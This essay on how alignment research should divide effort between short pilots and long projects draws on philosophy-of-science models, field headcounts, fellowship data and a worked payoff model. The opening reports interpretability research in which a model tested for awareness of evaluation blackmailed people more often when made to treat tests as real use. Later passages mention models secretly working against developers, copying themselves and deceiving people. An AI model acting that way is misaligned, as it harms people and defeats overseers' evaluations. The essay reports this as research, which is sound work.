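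Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which uses objective tasks mostly at the end of a project, provides better evidence of how proxies mislead. According to Google DeepMind, the group's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests began when someone wondered what would happen if they adjusted the model's internal activity so that it treated the tests as real use. With that adjustment, the model blackmailed people more often in the test scenarios. The result was striking, but the blackmail rate would have been a terrible target, because if the researchers had searched for whatever adjustment produced the most blackmail, the final rate would have reflected their search as much as the model's own tendencies.

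The more sensible target was to suppress the model's awareness of the test, and the easy way to measure that was to check whether the model still mentioned being tested. Several adjustments stopped these remarks entirely but left the blackmail unchanged. A team that had chosen the remarks as its proxy task could have stopped at any of these adjustments with a perfect score, but Lindsey's group had to keep experimenting to get a sense of what was going on. However, the group was helping with an audit before the model's release, so the episode is better evidence for exploring without a fixed target than for exploring for years.

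Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, made a fuller case for patience in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which appeared within days of Google DeepMind's post. His goal is to understand completely how neural networks work. He compares current methods to debugging software by printing a value here and there, which yields a small and possibly misleading clue each time. A programmer with a proper debugger sees several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects this kind of understanding to matter most when a model's outward behaviour cannot settle a question, such as whether it is secretly working against its developers. He also expects it to last longer, because researchers who don't know why a safety method works cannot tell when it will stop working, and the systems that matter most will probably differ a lot from today's.

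Gao agrees that a field needs good feedback, and he wants stricter measures than the usual ones. One is to replace a model's internal activity with what the proposed explanation predicts and see whether the model performs as well as before. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can devise, so they start with weaker tests and try to work up to stricter ones. He reports progress on the weaker tests. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads, which together had over 1,500 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao notes that the comparison favours the newer work, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers had to explain an existing one.

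He also identifies an incentive problem that frequent reviews would probably make worse. Few people want to write a paper that explains an already explained behaviour more rigorously, because the new explanation looks no more impressive than the old one. His next big target is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, from which he hopes researchers would learn how to do the same for GPT-2.

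One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* called full understanding unattainable because no person can hold all the detail in an AI. Even answering one narrow question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. If Gao would settle for explanations that are merely much more robust, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious instead of pragmatic. Nanda once hoped for full understanding too, but according to Wiblin he now thinks the most ambitious version of it is probably dead. The commenter still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, partly because their results seem more likely to apply to very different future systems.

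Long projects also rely on proxies to measure progress, and they have more time to follow a bad one. Google DeepMind's team says it made this mistake when it spent months improving a score for how accurately sparse autoencoders reproduced a model's internal activity, without knowing what level of accuracy would be useful.

### What would count against long projects

Another commenter on Gao's essay suggested that researchers should call a direction promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Many defenders of long projects probably believe something like this. But a project could meet that standard for nine years without producing anything, so critics need evidence that could arrive sooner.

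Some of the evidence could come from work that teams have already finished. If independent groups had been as close to reaching the results of the long projects as those of the short ones, the argument about replaceable work would give no reason to prefer long projects. Ngo's argument would be much weaker if most of the projects behind the field's important results had looked promising within their first few weeks, since a team with a strict time limit would have continued them anyway. Someone would have to check this against dated notes and early drafts, because people who remember a success tend to remember early signs of it.

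If the argument from fixed costs is right, researchers should become much more productive after they have settled into a problem. If their output levelled off after the first month, the argument would justify projects of a few months but not of several years. It would also be weaker if preparation became faster, even if it had been correct when preparation took half a year.

Gao's claim about durability may be the easiest to test. Researchers could take some safety methods they understand and others they adopted only because they worked, apply both unchanged to the next two generations of models, and count the failures. If the methods they understood failed just as often, Gao would lose one of his two main reasons for spending years on understanding.

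## The case for variety across the field rather than within each team

A team that spends five years on one problem may find that it chose badly. But if forty teams each take that risk on a different problem, the field explores forty problems without any team having to drop an idea after two weeks. Philosophers of science have studied for decades how a community should divide its researchers among problems and methods, mostly with simple mathematical models of how scientists choose what to work on.

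### When people who agree should split up

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives any one chemist the better chance, so everyone uses it. They still have not found the structure, because only model building could have revealed it.

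In the simplest version of Kitcher's model, a method that *n* people use succeeds with probability *p*(1 − exp(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the method's promise, its chance of success with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly it responds to extra people. To keep the algebra short, Kitcher assumes that the two methods will not both succeed. As a made-up example, suppose twenty chemists can each choose crystallography, with a promise of 60%, or model building, with a promise of 30%, and *k* is 0.2 for both. A chemist working alone would have an 11% chance with crystallography and a 5% chance with model building. But if the other nineteen had already chosen crystallography, the twentieth would add only about a quarter of a percentage point to the community's chance of success by joining them, and more than five points by choosing model building.

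| Crystallographers and model builders | Crystallography succeeds | Model building succeeds | Someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 58.9% | 0% | 58.9% |
| 15 and 5 | 57.0% | 19.0% | 76.0% |
| 12 and 8 | 54.6% | 23.9% | 78.5% |

The best division puts 12 chemists on crystallography and 8 on model building. Kitcher's formula for the number who should use the better method is (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*k*, where *N* is the size of the community, and it gives 11.7. With the same *k* and *N*, at least one chemist should switch to model building unless crystallography is about 45 times as promising. So the chemists can all agree on which method is better and still do badly if they all choose it.

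Kitcher then asked what would happen if the chemists cared only about winning a prize. He assumed that everyone using the successful method would be equally likely to win, so each chemist's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of chemists using it. In the example, some would switch methods until 15 were using crystallography and 5 were building models. Nobody would then gain by switching, and the community would do nearly as well as it could, although none of the chemists was trying to help it.

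This fails when a method needs a critical mass of people. In Kitcher's other version, a method's chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as people join, so the first few add little. Suppose each method needs eight people to reach its full promise. If all twenty chemists use crystallography, each has a 3% chance of the prize, and one who leaves to build models alone has only 1.3%. Nobody leaves, so the community's chance of success stays at 60% when it could be 90%. But if the head of a laboratory moves four people to model building together, each of them has a 3.75% chance, which is better than staying. Kitcher concluded that some local autocracy can make a scientific community more flexible.

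This version fits the view that each team should concentrate on one approach while the field as a whole pursues several. A researcher who gives one day a week to an unpopular approach may never get far enough to learn anything about it, whereas a team that commits to it can. But in the same model, if a method needs the whole community to reach its full promise, variety is a mistake and everyone should work on the more promising method.

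### Credit for coming first

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) applies similar reasoning to the custom of crediting a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. He explains the custom as a way to divide resources among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. A researcher who joins a crowded programme will probably be beaten to the discovery and get no credit, which is a reason to try a less popular one.

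In practice, scientists lose fairly little by coming second. Stein (2021) used records of standardised discoveries to identify races between teams and compare the winners with the losers. The losing teams were only 2.5% less likely to publish, though they were 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 20% fewer citations. The effects on academic careers were modest. Scientists therefore have less reason to leave a crowded topic than they do in the models. The custom of rewarding whoever comes first also has a drawback that Kitcher and Strevens left out. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argues that it systematically discourages scientists from repeating one another's work, and alignment research already seems to have few replications.

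The models may also be fragile. Michael Weisberg's project summary, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models and got qualitatively different behaviour. Kitcher had admitted that his prize-seekers need a good idea of how likely each method is to succeed, and defended this as a normal idealisation.

His most doubtful assumption for alignment research is that everyone can recognise a correct answer. Chemists can check a molecule's structure, while alignment researchers have only proxy tasks. Without a recognisable correct answer to compete for, researchers compete for jobs, citations and funding, which may be easier to get on a topic that many people already follow. The basic arithmetic about diminishing returns still holds, but this objection makes it much harder to hope that ambition by itself will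 spread people out.

### Sharing results more slowly

A field that starts out varied can also lose that variety when everyone hears the same bad news about an idea. The philosopher Kevin Zollman published simulations of this in 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains them with an example about doctors. An established drug works 50% of the time. A new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse, and they start with random opinions. In each round, the doctors each give the drug they currently prefer to 1,000 patients, then update their opinions based on their own results and those of any colleagues they are in touch with.

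On average the new drug helps one more patient in every thousand, but chance alone commonly moves the total by about 16, so misleading results are frequent. If all the doctors share all their results, a run of bad luck can persuade all of them to give up the new drug at once. Nobody prescribes it after that, so no new data can correct the mistake. If the doctors form a ring in which each hears only from two neighbours, the bad news travels slowly, a few of them keep prescribing the new drug, and their later results can persuade the others to return to it. Zollman found that the ring took longer to agree but was more often right.

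Rosenstock and her colleagues reran the simulations with a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 doctors and the original tiny difference between the drugs, the ring reached the right answer in 100% of runs and the fully connected group in 99.12%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group took 20. They conclude that limiting communication helps only when few people are working on a question, each collects little data at a time, and the options are nearly equal in quality, and that otherwise it just slows everyone down.

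The field as a whole probably doesn't meet those conditions, though a small corner of it might, for example if a handful of people were comparing similar training methods on noisy proxy tasks. Even where the conditions hold, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than withholding information from researchers. Researchers can be more stubborn, keep testing the option that looks worse, or demand more data before they rule anything out.

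Stubbornness worked in Zollman's simulations too. When the doctors began with very firm opinions, the fully connected group did best, because its members had plenty of information and were slow to act on it. When doctors with firm opinions communicated poorly, many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. If this applies to alignment teams at all, they should tell each other about failures quickly but be slow to abandon their own projects because of another team's failure. A team committed to its problem for years would naturally be slow to abandon it.

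Zollman's historical example has held up less well than his simulations. For much of the twentieth century, doctors attributed stomach ulcers mainly to acid, and Robin Warren and Barry Marshall did not show that a bacterium was the major cause until the 1980s. The usual explanation for the delay is that researchers gave up on bacteria after reading a 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, who examined 1,180 people and found none, using a method that could not detect the right kind. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) reviewed the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Earlier workers had blamed the wrong microbes, others had failed to repeat their results, and surgery to reduce acid seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues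 add that other historical cases of harm from too much communication may be hard to find.

The more general idea has better support. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* reviews ways to improve group decisions and argues that many of them work because members hold on to different solutions for longer before agreeing. The variety has to be temporary, though, because a group that never drops a bad idea keeps wasting effort on it.

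### Looking for what others neglect

AE Studio, a software consultancy with about 150 staff when it set out its plans, has made the most explicit case for variety in alignment research. It argued that researchers had explored only a small part of the plausible approaches, and that the dominant ones might be dead ends that look promising only because they are better than similar approaches. So it planned to take "many shots on goal" with ideas that few others were pursuing.

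The company listed ten examples. One was to study how human brains produce empathy and other social behaviour and build similar mechanisms into AI systems. Another was to use brain recordings as feedback when training a model. Some of the ten, such as lobbying governments to fund alignment research, were not experiments. The company also invited outsiders to submit neglected ideas for small prizes and considered searching a large collection of alignment writing for gaps. According to Arb Research, which produces the annual *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, the programme prioritises methods that would make models more capable as well as better aligned. Developers would have a commercial reason to adopt such methods, though other companies would also have a reason to find them.

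AE Studio supports its plan with a short calculation. If each of 100 neglected approaches has a 1% chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one is crucial is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 approaches, it is over 99%. The company acknowledges that this treats the approaches as independent, but the result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead there is a 90% chance that all neglected approaches are worthless and a 10% chance that they are a rich source, in which case each has a 10% chance of being crucial. Each approach still has a 1% chance on average, but the chance that at least one of the hundred is crucial drops to about 10%, and adding another 900 would hardly raise it.

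The 63% is also only the chance that a crucial approach exists among the hundred. Someone still has to work on it long enough to see that it is crucial, and a company that spreads its staff over many ideas may leave each idea below the critical mass in Kitcher's second model. AE Studio is an odd representative of the case for variety across the field, because it wants a good deal of variety inside one organisation too.

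Some alignment researchers reply that nobody should choose an approach just because it is different. If people start from very different places and arrive at the same problem after years of work, their agreement is some evidence that the problem is a real bottleneck. Telling half of them to work on something else would move those people from the approach they think best to one they think worse.

Part of the answer is in Kitcher's model, where the chemists also agree and should still divide their work. The choice of direction should depend on how much one more person would add. If a promising direction has five people and needs thirty, the researchers who favour it are right to join, but if it has three hundred, some of them should probably leave even if they still think it is the best one. Agreement is also strong evidence when people reached it separately, and much weaker evidence when they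 read the same posts and trained under the same mentors or, in the case of AI agents, run on the same underlying model.

### How the field is spread

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* is still the best public overview of who works on what. It covers the year to 30 November 2025, sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas, and estimates the number of full-time equivalents for some of them. The figures below come from Arb Research's longer text and from the review's separate pages on *Reverse engineering*, *Sparse Coding* and *Pragmatic interpretability*. The last column counts the papers and posts that the review lists under each agenda.

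| Agenda | Estimated full-time equivalents | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment: adjusting models by training them on feedback about their output | more than 500 | 18 |
| Reverse engineering: working out what computation a model's parts perform | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding, which includes work on SAEs | 50–100 | 44 |
| Pragmatic interpretability, the approach of Google DeepMind's team | 30–60 | 3 |

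These are rough guesses by reviewers who spent about two hours on each entry, were not specialists in most of the topics, and used only public information. People and work can appear under several agendas, according to the review's *Methodology* page, so adding the numbers would count some researchers twice. Leo Gao, for example, is listed under both reverse engineering and sparse coding. The figure of more than 500 covers the post-training teams at most AI companies, and much of their work would happen anyway because it improves products. The last column depends on where the reviewers drew the boundaries, so it doesn't measure productivity.

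The review also contained some errors. A commenter who described the AE Studio work as "our" outputs reported that the entry on neglected approaches gave made-up titles for all three of its papers and posts, although the links were correct. The commenter also said the entry cited a critique that did not seem to exist. The reviewers say they wrote the text themselves and used language models only for limited tasks such as sorting links.

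Even if the headcounts are wrong by a factor of two, people are distributed very unevenly. One of the smaller agendas is "Scientist AI", which aims to build systems that model the world without pursuing goals in it. The *Shallow Review* lists two outputs for it, three for tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves, and 57 for miscellaneous attempts to make current models misbehave. An uneven spread isn't necessarily a mistake, because some agendas should have more people than others, and Kitcher's best division was also uneven.

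A list of 70 agendas may also overstate how varied the field is, because projects with different names can rest on the same assumptions, as variants of one training recipe do. Arb Research says iterative alignment assumes, among other things, that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice, and that training a model to do what people want will also stop it doing what they don't want. If the second assumption is false, most of the work by those 500 or more people could fail together. The review labels many agendas by whether they are meant for an average, pessimistic or worst case. A funder could learn more from a headcount by those labels than from one by topic, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

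### What fellowships and grants add

Much of the field's new work begins in fellowships. The largest with detailed public figures is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which pairs early-career researchers with established ones. Its summer 2026 programme was its biggest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. It ran from 1 June to 20 August, and MATS offered each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing. If every fellow received both in full, the cohort cost about $5.2 million, before housing, food and staff.

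The autumn cohort ran for ten weeks and ended on 4 December. Most fellows in these programmes stay much longer, so the programmes are less like a large set of pilots than they look. MATS says that over 80% receive an extension of 6 to 12 months, with $7,680 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing. An extension therefore costs between about $94,000 and $188,000, several times as much as the original summer. This would be a very lenient way of dropping weak ideas, since at most one fellow in five stops. But extensions go to people rather than projects, and some fellows may use them to change projects.

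Whether all this produces variety depends largely on the mentors. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* analysis reports that about 2,200 people applied for the 120 places in summer 2026. Applicants choose research tracks, and the mentors' groups, called streams, rank the applicants. Someone with an unusual idea still has to find a mentor who wants it. Research managers comment on fellows' plans and help with stalled projects, and MATS says that mentorship is intentionally varied. But a newcomer with twelve weeks and an expert mentor would be sensible to start from one of the mentor's ideas. If fellows do this, the 120 projects can't represent many more than 100 directions, and may represent far fewer, since several mentors can work for the same organisation or share an outlook.

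The number of mentors has at least grown much faster than the number of fellows. The summer 2023 programme had 60 scholars and 15 mentors, according to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source. That was an average of four scholars per mentor, compared with 1.2 now. The groups that host fellows also differ a good deal, so a cohort spread over them is more varied than one in which everybody works on SAEs. They include Anthropic's Alignment Science team, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research. Fellows are also hosted by ARC, which works on mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, and LawZero, which wants to build AI that does not act as an agent.

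Having so few fellows per mentor could also be a problem, because one person working for a summer on a neglected approach is in the same position as the lone chemist who leaves to build models. MATS reports more than 215 publications in four years, with over 17,000 citations, and says 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in the field. Those are good results for a training programme, but they do not show how different the projects were or whether any established a direction the mentors had not already chosen.

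Anthropic runs its own fellowship, and its researchers do much of the mentoring. A company's programme is likely to be narrower than one that draws on many organisations, especially if fellows hope to be hired by the company. It can still be a reasonable use of the company's money if the company's agendas are short of people, as Perez thinks some existing agendas are.

Grant programmes are better placed to create variety on purpose because a funder sees many proposals side by side. One such programme is the Alignment Project, through which the UK AI Security Institute funds outside researchers. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists it among the efforts to map the field, and a map helps a funder see which topics no one is working on. But a panel that scores each proposal on its own merits and funds the highest scorers will make the same mistake as Kitcher's chemists. If crystallography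 is the better method, the twenty best proposals may all be for crystallography. To avoid this, the panel has to consider what each proposal would add to those already accepted, and sometimes choose one with a lower score. Studies of grant size in other sciences are relevant to how much each project should get. But if an approach needs a critical mass, funding four people to work on it together will do more than funding four isolated researchers for a summer each.

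## A worked model of how many projects to try

A small calculation shows the conditions under which each of the three views would be right. Suppose a team has 52 weeks and plenty of ideas. It gives *n* of them a two-week pilot each, picks the one that looks best, and spends the rest of the year on it. How many pilots should it run?

### One team with one year

Suppose an average project is worth 1 if the team spends the whole year on it, and project values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of projects are then worth between 0 and 2, and about one in six would do more harm than good. The team can't see these values, so it judges projects by their pilots. Pilot informativeness, *r*, is the correlation between how promising a pilot looks and how valuable the full project would be. If *r* is 0, the pilots give no information about value,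 and if it is 1, the team can use them to rank the ideas perfectly.

The expected payoff for the year is

(52 − 2*n*)/52 × (1 + *r* · *m*(*n*))

The first factor is the share of the year left after the pilots. In the second, *m*(*n*) is how many standard deviations above the average the best of *n* pilots is expected to be. It is 0 for one pilot, 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the integral for *m*(*n*), *n*∫*x* Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(*x*) d*x*, where φ is the bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the area under it to the left of *x*.

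The formula multiplies *m*(*n*) by *r* because part of the best-looking pilot's lead is usually luck. With four pilots and an *r* of 0.5, the winner looks 1.03 standard deviations better than average, but only half of that lead is real, so the project is worth about 1.51 on average. The team has 44 of its 52 weeks left, which reduces the payoff to 1.28.

| Pilots | Weeks left | *m*(*n*) | Payoff if *r* = 0.2 | Payoff if *r* = 0.5 | Payoff if *r* = 0.8 |
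|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, pick at random | 52 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 48 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 46 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.26 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 44 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.28 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 42 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 40 | 1.27 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.55 |
| 8 | 36 | 1.42 | 0.89 | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| 12 | 28 | 1.63 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1.24 |

When *r* is 0.5, the best number of pilots is four. The fourth pilot makes the chosen project about 6% more valuable and uses up about 4% of the remaining time, while a fifth would slightly lower the overall payoff. But any number from three to six gives a payoff within about 2% of the best, so the team needn't worry much about the exact number.

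The team should worry more about *r*. When *r* is 0.2, three pilots are best by a small margin, and the payoff of 1.03 is barely more than the team would get by picking an idea at random and starting in January. Below about 0.15, no number of pilots is worth the time. Even if pilots were perfect, the team should run only five, because each additional pilot improves the best idea found by less than the one before.

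If the standard deviation of values were *s* instead of 1, the formula would contain *r* · *s* · *m*(*n*), so doubling the spread has the same effect as doubling the informativeness, *r*. As long as values follow a bell curve, the best number of pilots of this length never rises above seven, however large the spread or the informativeness.

### Testing in parallel or in turn

The economist Richard Nelson worked on a similar problem for the US Air Force at the RAND Corporation. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he recommended parallel projects in the early, cheap stages of development, especially when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which option was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. He published a fuller version in 1961, and *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through its main example.

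The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance of revealing a poor one, which needs $100 million and 50 months. Scherer adds the option, which Nelson left out, of building prototypes one at a time and stopping at the first good design. The last column counts each month of delay as a $1 million cost.

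| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three in turn | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, because the second often saves the Air Force from developing a poor design. At this cost of delay, three are best. If a month's delay cost less than about half a million dollars, building prototypes one after another would be better than any of the parallel plans. So people who expect dangerous AI soon have a reason to run pilots in parallel, provided they have the staff. In Scherer's simulations, splitting the trials into two rounds, with the trials in each round run in parallel, was much more profitable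 than running them all at once, but a third or fourth round added little.

A single team can do better by running its two-week pilots one at a time and committing to the first that scores at least 0.7 standard deviations above average. When *r* is 0.5, this raises its expected payoff from 1.28 to about 1.38. The team still runs about four pilots on average, but the number in a given year depends on how soon a good one turns up.

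Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out the best rule for searching like this when the options differ. He imagined a row of closed boxes, each with an unknown reward *X* and a cost *c* for opening it. The searcher can open as many as she likes but keeps only the best reward. Weitzman gives each box a reservation value *z*, the size of a sure reward that would make opening the box just barely worthwhile. Leaving aside the time each box takes, *z* solves

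*c* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the box's reward exceeds *z*, counting zero when it doesn't. The searcher opens the box with the highest *z* first and stops once she holds a reward larger than the *z* of every box still closed.

For example, a team might have two ideas that each take two weeks to test. The risky one has a 20% chance of saving the field 50 weeks of work, and the safe one has an 80% chance of saving 30. For the risky idea *z* is 40, because a 20% chance of saving 10 weeks more than that is worth two weeks of testing. For the safe idea *z* is 27.5. The team should therefore test the risky idea first, even though the safe one has a higher expected gain after subtracting test time (22 weeks against 8). If the risky idea succeeds, the team can stop, whereas after a success with the safe one it should still test the risky one.

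The advantage of the right order is small here, 25.6 weeks against 25.2, as it was in Weitzman's example. If the team has time for only one test, the advantage disappears and the team should choose the safe idea. Weitzman expected tight deadlines to generally push a searcher toward less risky options.

When all the rewards are equal and only one alternative has to succeed, his rule orders the alternatives by their chance of success per day, whereas the rule for steps within a project orders them by their chance of failure per day.

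In Weitzman's model, the searcher learns exactly what is in a box by opening it, and she can't take a box she hasn't opened. An alignment pilot reveals much less about a project, and teams sometimes commit without one, as OpenAI's team did with RLHF. In *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, Doval (2017) lets the searcher take an unopened box, which saves the effort of inspecting it but risks disappointment. This option can change both the best order for opening boxes and the best time to stop.

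### Dropping half at a time

So far, every pilot has been the same length, and the team has learned nothing from a pilot until it ended. Machine-learning engineers face a similar problem when they choose a model's training settings, because training a model to the end with each of the candidate settings takes too much computing. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) used a procedure called successive halving, which other researchers had proposed in 2013. It gives every candidate a small equal budget, drops the worse half, and repeats with larger budgets until one is left.

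A team with eight ideas and 12 weeks for testing could spend four weeks on each of three rounds. It would test all eight ideas for half a week each, then the best four for a week each, and then the best two for two weeks each. The final two would each get three and a half weeks of testing in total, compared with a week and a half if the team divided its time equally among all eight.

Jamieson and Talwalkar's method typically reached similar accuracy about ten times faster than standard methods. They also identified a limit that matters more for research. A candidate's score eventually settles, but nobody knows how quickly, so no early score can prove that a candidate isn't the best. The method may drop a slow starter in the first round.

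The procedure also doesn't specify how many candidates to start with. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, call this the "*n* versus *B*/*n*" problem, since a budget *B* split among *n* candidates gives each *B*/*n* on average. They recommend many candidates when quality shows early or most candidates are poor, and few when early results are unreliable or the candidates are nearly equal. The arguments for short and long projects often depend on which of these descriptions fits alignment research.

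The team faces the same choice when it sets the length of its pilots. Suppose the only error in a pilot's results is random noise, which averages out over time. If two weeks give an *r* of 0.5, one week gives about 0.38 and four weeks about 0.63. The best plan with one-week pilots is to run six, for a payoff of 1.31. With four-week pilots it is to run three, for a payoff of 1.18, so the shorter pilots do slightly better. But if an idea needs a week of setup before it produces any results, a one-week pilot has an *r* of zero, and if a pilot tests the wrong thing, running it longer won't help.

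Li and colleagues' method, Hyperband, doesn't require knowing which case applies. It runs successive halving several times with about the same total budget but different numbers of candidates, and in one of these runs every candidate gets the full training. It was 5 to 30 times faster than popular alternatives. A large alignment group could copy the idea by protecting a few projects from early review. Its projects would be harder to compare than training settings, though, because a pilot on lie detection and a pilot on training data aren't scored on the same scale, as training settings are.

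### When a few projects are worth most of the total

A bell curve assigns little probability to extraordinary projects. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of total profits in the samples he and a colleague studied. Some researchers in Sempere's grant exercise had similar beliefs about AI safety grants.

Suppose that one idea in twenty is worth 20 and the rest are worth nothing. The average is still 1, and the standard deviation is about 4.4. With perfect pilots, the best number to run is 11, compared with seven for a bell curve of the same spread, and the expected payoff is about 5.0. The team should expect most years to fail, since there is a 57% chance that none of the 11 ideas is a winner. If it runs the pilots one at a time and stops at the first winner, its expected payoff rises to about 8.7.

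Those figures are for pilots that always distinguish winners from worthless ideas. If pilots passed only half of the winners but no worthless ideas, the best number to run would still be 11, with a payoff of about 3.0. If they passed every winner but also a fifth of the worthless ideas, most ideas that passed would be worthless. The best number would then fall to seven and the payoff to 2.6.

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, studied the same question for companies that test website changes on samples of users. If very large successes are rare enough, a company should run a few big experiments, because tests below a certain size rarely change anyone's mind. If the distribution has a sufficiently fat tail, meaning that huge successes are much more common than under a bell curve, the company should test more ideas on fewer users each. Small tests can still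 detect the largest effects, which account for most of the total value.

In their 2018 draft *A/B Testing*, Azevedo and colleagues put the dividing line at whether the distribution's third moment, an average of cubed values, is finite. In about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's Bing, the tails were so fat that even the variance appeared to be infinite. They concluded that Bing's average test was larger than necessary and that Bing should test more ideas.

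This is good evidence about Bing, but Bing had two advantages over an alignment team. It could adopt every change that worked, while a small team can pursue only one or two ideas. Its tests also directly measured what it wanted to improve, and they averaged about 20 million users.

Scannell and Bosley (2016) came to a different conclusion in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, a study of drug discovery, where early tests are much less reliable. They modelled a company that screens a huge number of molecules for the few that would succeed as medicines. Their "predictive validity", the correlation between a molecule's test score and its eventual result, is almost the same quantity as *r*. Over much of the range they examined, raising this correlation by 0.1 improved the company's decisions more than screening ten times as many molecules. When the correlation was very low, extra screening hardly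 helped.

Their result applies less well to a team that runs four pilots. Going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 raises *m*(*n*) by about a fifth, from 3.24 to 3.85, and raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 has nearly the same effect on the chosen project. But going from four candidates to 40 more than doubles *m*(*n*). A small team would therefore gain a lot from running more pilots if they took no time, and AI agents are now making pilots much quicker to run. Improving the pilots matters more than adding to them only once a team can run very many.

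### Projects that need time

The formula assumes that a project with half the time yields half the value, which defenders of long projects would reject. If value grows with the square of the time spent, half a year yields a quarter as much as a full year. The best number of pilots at an *r* of 0.5 then falls from four to three, and the payoff falls from 1.28 to 1.11. At an *r* of 0.2, the team does better without pilots. If value instead grows with the square root of time, six or seven pilots are best at an *r* of 0.5.

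A minimum scale has a more abrupt effect. If a project needs at least 46 weeks to yield anything, the team has time for at most three pilots. If it needs the full year, the team has to choose a project without running any pilots.

However, a long project is also a reason to choose carefully. Suppose a team commits for five years instead of one, with value again proportional to time. At an *r* of 0.5, it should run 14 or 15 two-week pilots first, and even at 0.2 it should run nine or ten, because each pilot takes a much smaller share of five years and a bad choice wastes much more time. Pilots probably predict a five-year project less well than a one-year project, but the case for starting a multi-year project without testing alternatives still requires a very low *r* or a steep rise in returns.

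### Ideas that fail together

The model also treats ideas as independent. If a team's ideas all rest on the same assumption, they tend to be good or bad together, so the team gains less by choosing the best one. If the values of any two ideas have a correlation of 0.5 and *r* is 0.5, the best number of pilots falls to three and the payoff to 1.08. At a correlation of 0.8, the team does best to pick any of the ideas and begin.

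Scherer illustrates this point with a dartboard of 100 possible payoffs, where hitting the same one twice earns nothing extra. Even when he threw 100 darts at random, about 36 landed on a payoff he had already hit. He expected more duplicates, and lower returns, from an organisation that favours certain broad technical approaches. An advantage of similar ideas is that a pilot of one provides evidence about the others. If the first two variants of a training recipe fail for the same reason, the team may be able to drop the other 38 and look somewhere else.

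Similarity matters even more to the field. Suppose 40 teams work on independent ideas and only the best result counts, because everybody can adopt it. If every team picks an idea at random and spends the whole year on it, the best of the 40 projects is worth about 3.16 on average. If each team first runs four pilots with an *r* of 0.5, the best is worth about 2.99. The pilots improve the typical project, but the field would keep the best of 40 anyway, so it gains more from the extra weeks of work. This is the model's strongest support for the view that variety should come from the field.

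The advantage depends heavily on the assumptions, though. With only ten teams, the two plans are almost equal. If the field benefits from every good project, not just the best one, pilots are clearly better, with 1.28 per team against 1.00. If the 40 teams' ideas have a correlation of 0.8, the best of the projects chosen at random is worth about 1.97 instead of 3.16.

### Where the views part

People who accept the model can still disagree about how many projects to try, because they give different answers to four questions of fact.

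- How much do projects differ in value? If a few are worth most of the total, teams should test many ideas and stop when they find a winner. If most competent projects are worth about the same, they should pick one and get to work.
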